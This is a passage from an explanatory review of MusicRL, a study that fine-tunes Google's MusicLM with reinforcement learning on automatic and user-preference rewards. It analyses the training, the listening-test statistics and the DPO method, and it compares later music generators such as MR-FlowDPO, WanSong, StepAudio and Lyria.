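In a smaller check by Kim and colleagues, two of the researchers judged 30 Music Arena pairs. One agreed with the recorded votes on 19 pairs and the other on 21, but they agreed with each other on 26. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but it suggests that comparing researchers with anonymous users, the kind of comparison behind MusicRL's 60%, may understate how much people with similar backgrounds agree.

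The newer work partly supports the MusicRL researchers' view of what users want. Adding the prompt to TuneJury's input changed its choice on 169 test pairs. It was right on 89 of them with the prompt and 80 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the raters for one of TuneJury's datasets never saw the prompts, and another dataset had no prompts, so those choices could hardly depend on how well the music matched the text.

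Ma and colleagues also tested how well their model's scores for musicality and text match explained votes on Music Arena. When they used both scores together, musicality had about six times the weight of text match. But the text-match score alone still predicted the winner 70% of the time, compared with 73% for musicality alone. The two scores are closely correlated, so it is hard to separate their effects.

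For sound quality, by contrast, Ma and colleagues found a stronger link to users' choices than MusicRL did. They tested the production-quality score from Audiobox Aesthetics, the rating model that Jonason and colleagues used as a reward for piano music. It predicted the winner on Music Arena 67.5% of the time, while MusicRL's quality score predicted the winner in only 53.3% of MusicRL's pairs. The scores come from different models, and a better generator may be better at everything, not just sound quality. Still, the gap suggests that MusicRL's experiment understated how much users care about quality, because its clips differed so little in quality.

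### Training MusicRL-U

Cideron and colleagues fine-tuned MusicLM on the user-preference reward for 5,000 steps and kept the version from step 2,000. As with the quality score, they averaged the reward over the first and last 20 seconds of each clip.

| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| User-preference score | −1.5 | Above 1.5 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| MuLan score (−1 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.55 |

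In the Bradley–Terry model, a clip that scores 3 points more than another should win 95% of the time. Listeners preferred MusicRL-U to MusicLM in 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The reward model's scores therefore seem to be too high a measure of the improvement, although listeners may have heard a version from earlier in training than the one with the highest scores.

A reward model with 60% accuracy could help this much because that figure measures how well it separates two clips from the same model, where the differences are small. Training pushes every clip toward higher reward, and after thousands of steps the new clips can differ from the old ones far more than two MusicLM clips differ from each other. Random errors in the reward largely cancel out over these steps, but training amplifies systematic errors.

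The quality score rose by half a point even though it was not part of the reward. That is more than half the gain made by MusicRL-R, which was trained directly on both the quality and MuLan scores. Cideron and colleagues call the improvement marginal in their analysis of user preferences, but elsewhere they conclude that user feedback particularly improves audio quality. The second description fits the numbers better, and the rise is further evidence that users cared about clean sound.

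The small fall in the MuLan score fits the finding that the reward model makes little use of the prompt. If a pleasant clip scores well whatever the user asked for, the reward does little to train the generator to follow the request. When the researchers trained for longer, the MuLan score fell drastically.

Kim and colleagues saw a different side effect when they used TuneJury to improve a small audio generator. They had it generate 900 clips, then fine-tuned it on the 90 with the highest scores. At the highest learning rate, the average TuneJury score rose from −0.26 to 0.15 and text match improved slightly, but a measure of distance from real recordings rose from 1.76 to 2.43. They didn't ask listeners whether the music had improved.

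Another problem for MusicRL-U was that the users had judged clips from a different version of MusicLM than the one the researchers fine-tuned. From the start, the reward model was scoring output from a model it hadn't been trained on. Cideron and colleagues propose collecting new votes on clips from the fine-tuned model as it changes, and using them to update the reward model.

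## MusicRL-RU: combining the rewards, and the listening test of all four models

MusicRL-RU combines the automatic rewards used to train MusicRL-R with the user-preference reward used to train MusicRL-U. Cideron and colleagues compared it with both models and the original MusicLM in a single listening test.

### One reward after the other

Cideron and colleagues took the MusicRL-R checkpoint they had picked at step 10,000 and trained it for another 1,000 steps on the user-preference reward alone. Here the KL penalty measures distance from MusicRL-R instead of MusicLM, so the model can keep everything it gained in the first stage without being penalized.

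The researchers also tried training on all three rewards at once and found that it worked less well, but they give no figures. They hypothesise that the cause is timing. Training over-optimises the user-preference reward in under 2,000 steps, while the two automatic rewards need about 10,000, so a mixed run would have to stop too early for the automatic rewards or too late for the user reward. They also suggest that training on the user reward last may bring the model closer to human preferences.

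The training objective is consistent with this explanation. Let c be (1 − α)/α, r₁ the automatic reward and r₂ the user reward. With a true KL penalty, the ideal result of the first stage gives each clip a probability proportional to π₀ · e^(c·r₁), where π₀ is its probability under MusicLM. The second stage multiplies that by e^(c·r₂), which gives π₀ · e^(c·(r₁ + r₂)). Training on the sum of the rewards from the start has the same ideal result, so the order wouldn't matter if training ran to the end. In practice, training stops far earlier, and training in sequence lets the researchers choose a separate stopping point for each reward. A smaller weight on the user reward in the mixed run might have had the same effect, but the researchers don't say which weights they tried.

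The second stage raised the user-preference score considerably. The quality score rose slightly and the MuLan score fell slightly, the same pattern as in MusicRL-U.

### The listening test

The researchers collected 101 prompts covering a balanced range of genres, from Gregorian chant to an aggressive bagpipe tune over punk. They chose raters with more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles and fluency in written English. Each rater heard two clips made by different models from the same prompt and scored each clip from 1 to 5, considering text adherence, acoustic quality and overall appeal. Three raters judged each pair, giving 303 ratings for each comparison of two models.

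| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| MusicRL-R against MusicLM | 83% |
| MusicRL-U against MusicLM | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU against MusicLM | 87% |
| MusicRL-RU against MusicRL-R | 66% |
| MusicRL-RU against MusicRL-U | 62% |

MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U came out about level with each other.

These win rates leave out ties, which makes the differences look larger. Of the 303 ratings comparing MusicRL-R with MusicLM, MusicRL-R won 197 (65%), tied 67 (22.1%) and lost 39 (12.9%). Its 83% win rate is its share of the 236 ratings that weren't ties. If each tie counted as half a win, the figure would be 76%.

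The listening test compared the four models in six pairs and collected 1,818 ratings. Of these, 1,327 had a winner, so about 27% were ties. Across all its comparisons, MusicLM averaged 3.07 points and won 133 times. MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U both averaged 3.54, with 362 and 372 wins respectively. MusicRL-RU averaged 3.82 and won 460 times.

The researchers chart the share of ties for every comparison, but their text gives the figure for only one. A rough estimate from the totals and win rates is that raters had no preference in about a fifth of the other comparisons that involved MusicLM and about a third of those between fine-tuned models. On that estimate, MusicRL-RU's 62% win rate against MusicRL-U means that raters preferred it about 41% of the time, preferred MusicRL-U about 25% of the time and had no preference otherwise.

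The two kinds of reward also seem to overlap. Each one alone raised the average score by 0.47 points, but together they raised it by 0.75 rather than the sum, 0.94. Both improve sound quality, which probably explains some of the overlap.

Cideron and colleagues report that the differences in win rate are statistically significant. MusicRL-RU's lead over MusicLM is large enough to leave little doubt. Its lead over MusicRL-U is less certain, because three ratings of the same two clips are not independent. With about 200 ratings that had a winner, the 95% interval around the 62% win rate is 55% to 69% if all ratings are treated as independent. In the worst case, where the three raters of a pair always agree, it is about 50% to 74%.

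### What the raters were judging

Raters had instructions to consider three things, two of which MusicRL-R's training had rewarded. This gives MusicRL-R and MusicRL-RU an advantage in the test. That advantage may explain part of MusicRL-RU's lead over MusicRL-U, which had no reward for following the prompt.

It can't easily explain the lead over MusicRL-R, since both models had the automatic rewards and the user reward slightly lowered the MuLan score. The extra 1,000 steps of training probably don't explain it either, because the researchers had trained MusicRL-R for 20,000 steps and judged the version from step 10,000 the best. The 66% is therefore the strongest evidence in the experiment that users' choices added something. But the quality score rose too, and the raters gave only a single overall rating. Separate ratings for the three qualities would have helped show whether they heard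 better music or just cleaner sound.

The raters were also not the users whose choices had trained the reward model. Cideron and colleagues had argued that users' choices were worth collecting because raters differ from users in background and motivation, and the same argument applies to their test. If the two groups have different tastes, the test could understate or overstate how much users would like the new models. The researchers list this gap as a limitation and propose measuring the improvement with users. AI Test Kitchen already gave each visitor two clips to choose between, so the researchers could take the clips from two different models and count each model's trophies.

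As with MusicRL-R, the researchers picked the tested versions of MusicRL-U and MusicRL-RU by hand. Separate raters then did the scoring, so this doesn't invalidate the win rates. But the results depend on a person's decision about when to stop training as well as on reinforcement learning. Cideron and colleagues offer no automatic rule for stopping, so another team using the same rewards might stop at a worse point.

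The mismatch between the clips users had judged and the clips the reward model scored was probably larger here than for MusicRL-U, because this stage started from MusicRL-R, which had already changed during 10,000 steps of training. The short second stage limited the effect of this mismatch, and the new votes the researchers propose collecting would reduce it.

No outside team can repeat the experiment in full, because the 300,000 preferences are private. Herremans and Roy say this limits reproducibility, and they call for large open datasets that cover many cultures. Cideron and colleagues don't propose releasing the preferences, but they suggest keeping only choices where the user had a clear preference. They also suggest learning to train on smaller, more relevant sets, which could help adapt a model to one person. A trophy doesn't record how strongly the user felt, so finding the clear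 preferences would require another signal.

### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Much of the later work on music replaces MusicRL's reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains the generator on pairs of clips without a separate reward model.

DPO starts from the ideal result described above, in which a clip's new probability π is proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β). Here π₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty (it equals 1/c in the earlier notation). Solving for the reward gives:

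r = β · log(π / π₀) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The generator's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every clip. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels, and the loss for a pair with winner w and loser l is:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the implied chance that w wins is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the winner's log-probability by 3 and lowered the loser's by 2. The implied difference in reward is then 0.5, the implied chance is 62%, and the loss has fallen to 0.47.

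DPO is simpler and more stable than RLHF, and it doesn't have to generate clips during training. But it learns only from the pairs it has, whereas a reward model can also score new clips as the generator changes.

### Could automatic scores have done the same?

MusicRL-RU beat MusicRL-R after training on human choices, but better automatic scores might have produced the same gain. In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that MusicRL's method needs a lot of human annotation, and they built their preference pairs by computer instead.

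They worked with flow-matching models, which turn noise into audio in gradual steps. For each of 20,000 prompts, they generated 16 clips and scored them for text match, production quality and "semantic consistency", their stand-in for musicality. To measure semantic consistency, they trained a network on music to assign each moment of a clip to one of 1,024 learned sound patterns. The score is higher when the network is more confident in its assignments. A pair qualified only if one clip beat the other on all three scores, by a wide margin on at least one. This produced 90,000 pairs for DPO.

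In an appendix, the researchers compared this method with human labelling. They collected 32,000 pairs labelled by people and built another 32,000 automatically from the same pool of clips.

| Training pairs | Production quality | Content enjoyment | Text match | Distance from real recordings (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58 | 6.90 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 32,000 labelled by people | 7.80 | 7.21 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
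| 32,000 built automatically | 7.90 | 7.11 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90,000 built automatically | 8.08 | 7.31 | 0.38 | 1.23 |

Ziv and colleagues concluded that the human labels did not improve on their method. But every measure they compared is automatic, and they had also used two of them, the production-quality and text-match scores, to build the automatic pairs. With equal amounts of training data, the model trained on human pairs scored slightly better on the two measures not used to build pairs, content enjoyment and distance from real recordings. The differences are small, and no listeners compared the two models, so the experiment can't show whether the human labels captured something the scores missed.

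The researchers ran a listening test of their main model, which had learned only from automatic pairs. Professional annotators judged 100 pairs of instrumental clips, with five answers to each question. The new model's wins over the model it started from exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points for overall preference and by 20 for musicality, each give or take about 12 points. So training can improve musicality, as listeners judge it, without new human choices. Human judgement still entered indirectly, because the production-quality score comes from Audiobox Aesthetics, a model trained on people's ratings.

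A further experiment by Ziv and colleagues suggests why the choice of score matters. They measured how much a clip's tempo wandered, using the standard deviation of the estimated beats per minute across short windows. After training with the semantic-consistency score, which was aimed at a known flaw, this fell from 7.8 to 6.0. With Audiobox's content-enjoyment score, a general prediction of enjoyment, it rose slightly, to 8.2. Human choices have the advantage for flaws that nobody has thought to measure, provided that listeners notice them often enough to affect their votes.

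### What later systems kept and changed

Recent song generators still use human preferences, but their developers collect them differently from Google's team. Alibaba's WanSong, released in August 2026, uses separate reward models, so its developers have to guess much less about why a clip won, but annotators have to judge what the developers ask about.

WanSong's training also has two stages. According to the *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*, DPO comes first because it covers every stage of turning noise into music, so it helps with the overall structure of a song. A method called ReFL then adjusts the generator directly to raise the reward models' scores. ReFL works only in the last, low-noise steps, so it mainly improves fine detail, and the developers consider it easier for the generator to exploit. As in MusicRL-RU, the stage more prone to over-optimisation comes last. The developers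 don't report how much either stage improved the songs.

StepFun, another Chinese company, used far less data. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with about 500 prompts, made four combinations of description and lyrics for each, and generated four candidate songs per combination. Music experts ranked the candidates, and the researchers kept the pair with the largest gap from each group of four. This gave about 2,000 pairs for DPO, less than 1% of MusicRL's total. Cideron and colleagues had suggested a similar approach, using a small dataset of clear preferences.

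| Automatic score | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Musicality (1 to 10) | 5.64 | 5.75 |
| Content enjoyment (1 to 10) | 7.63 | 7.71 |
| Production quality (1 to 10) | 8.27 | 8.39 |
| Text match (similarity) | 0.416 | 0.447 |

Text match improved here but fell slightly in MusicRL-U, probably because StepFun's experts were instructed to consider whether a song followed its prompt and lyrics, while Google's users could ignore the prompt. The gains in the other scores are small. Feng and colleagues also relied on automatic scores to measure the effect of DPO. Their finished model did well in blind public votes, but those votes don't compare it with the version before DPO.

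Google has said much less about its own later models. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3*, a music generator released in February 2026, lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" as a risk mitigation, alongside dataset filtering and watermarking. This could describe a mixture of human preferences and automatic scores like MusicRL-RU's. But the card doesn't mention MusicRL or explain what the critic is or what the people judged, and since the phrase appears in a list of safety measures, the feedback may have concerned harmful output as much as musical taste. Lyria 3 is also a diffusion model, so MusicRL's method of rewarding token choices would have to be adapted for it.

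Shared staff link MusicRL to Lyria more clearly. The credits on Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3.5* page name five of MusicRL's researchers, Agostinelli, Kastelic, Verzetti, Borsos and McWilliams, among the developers of Lyria 2. They also name the first three among the developers of Lyria 3.

Lyria 3.5 is Google's newest music model. It first appeared in Google's Flow Music tool, and *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic* (McNeal, 2026) reported its arrival in the Gemini app in September. Google advertises better musicality, lyrics and vocals, but its product page gives no measurements and doesn't describe how the model was trained. The Lyria 3 model card also covers later versions, so its one line about human and critic feedback is the main public clue to whether Google still trains its music models on listeners' preferences.
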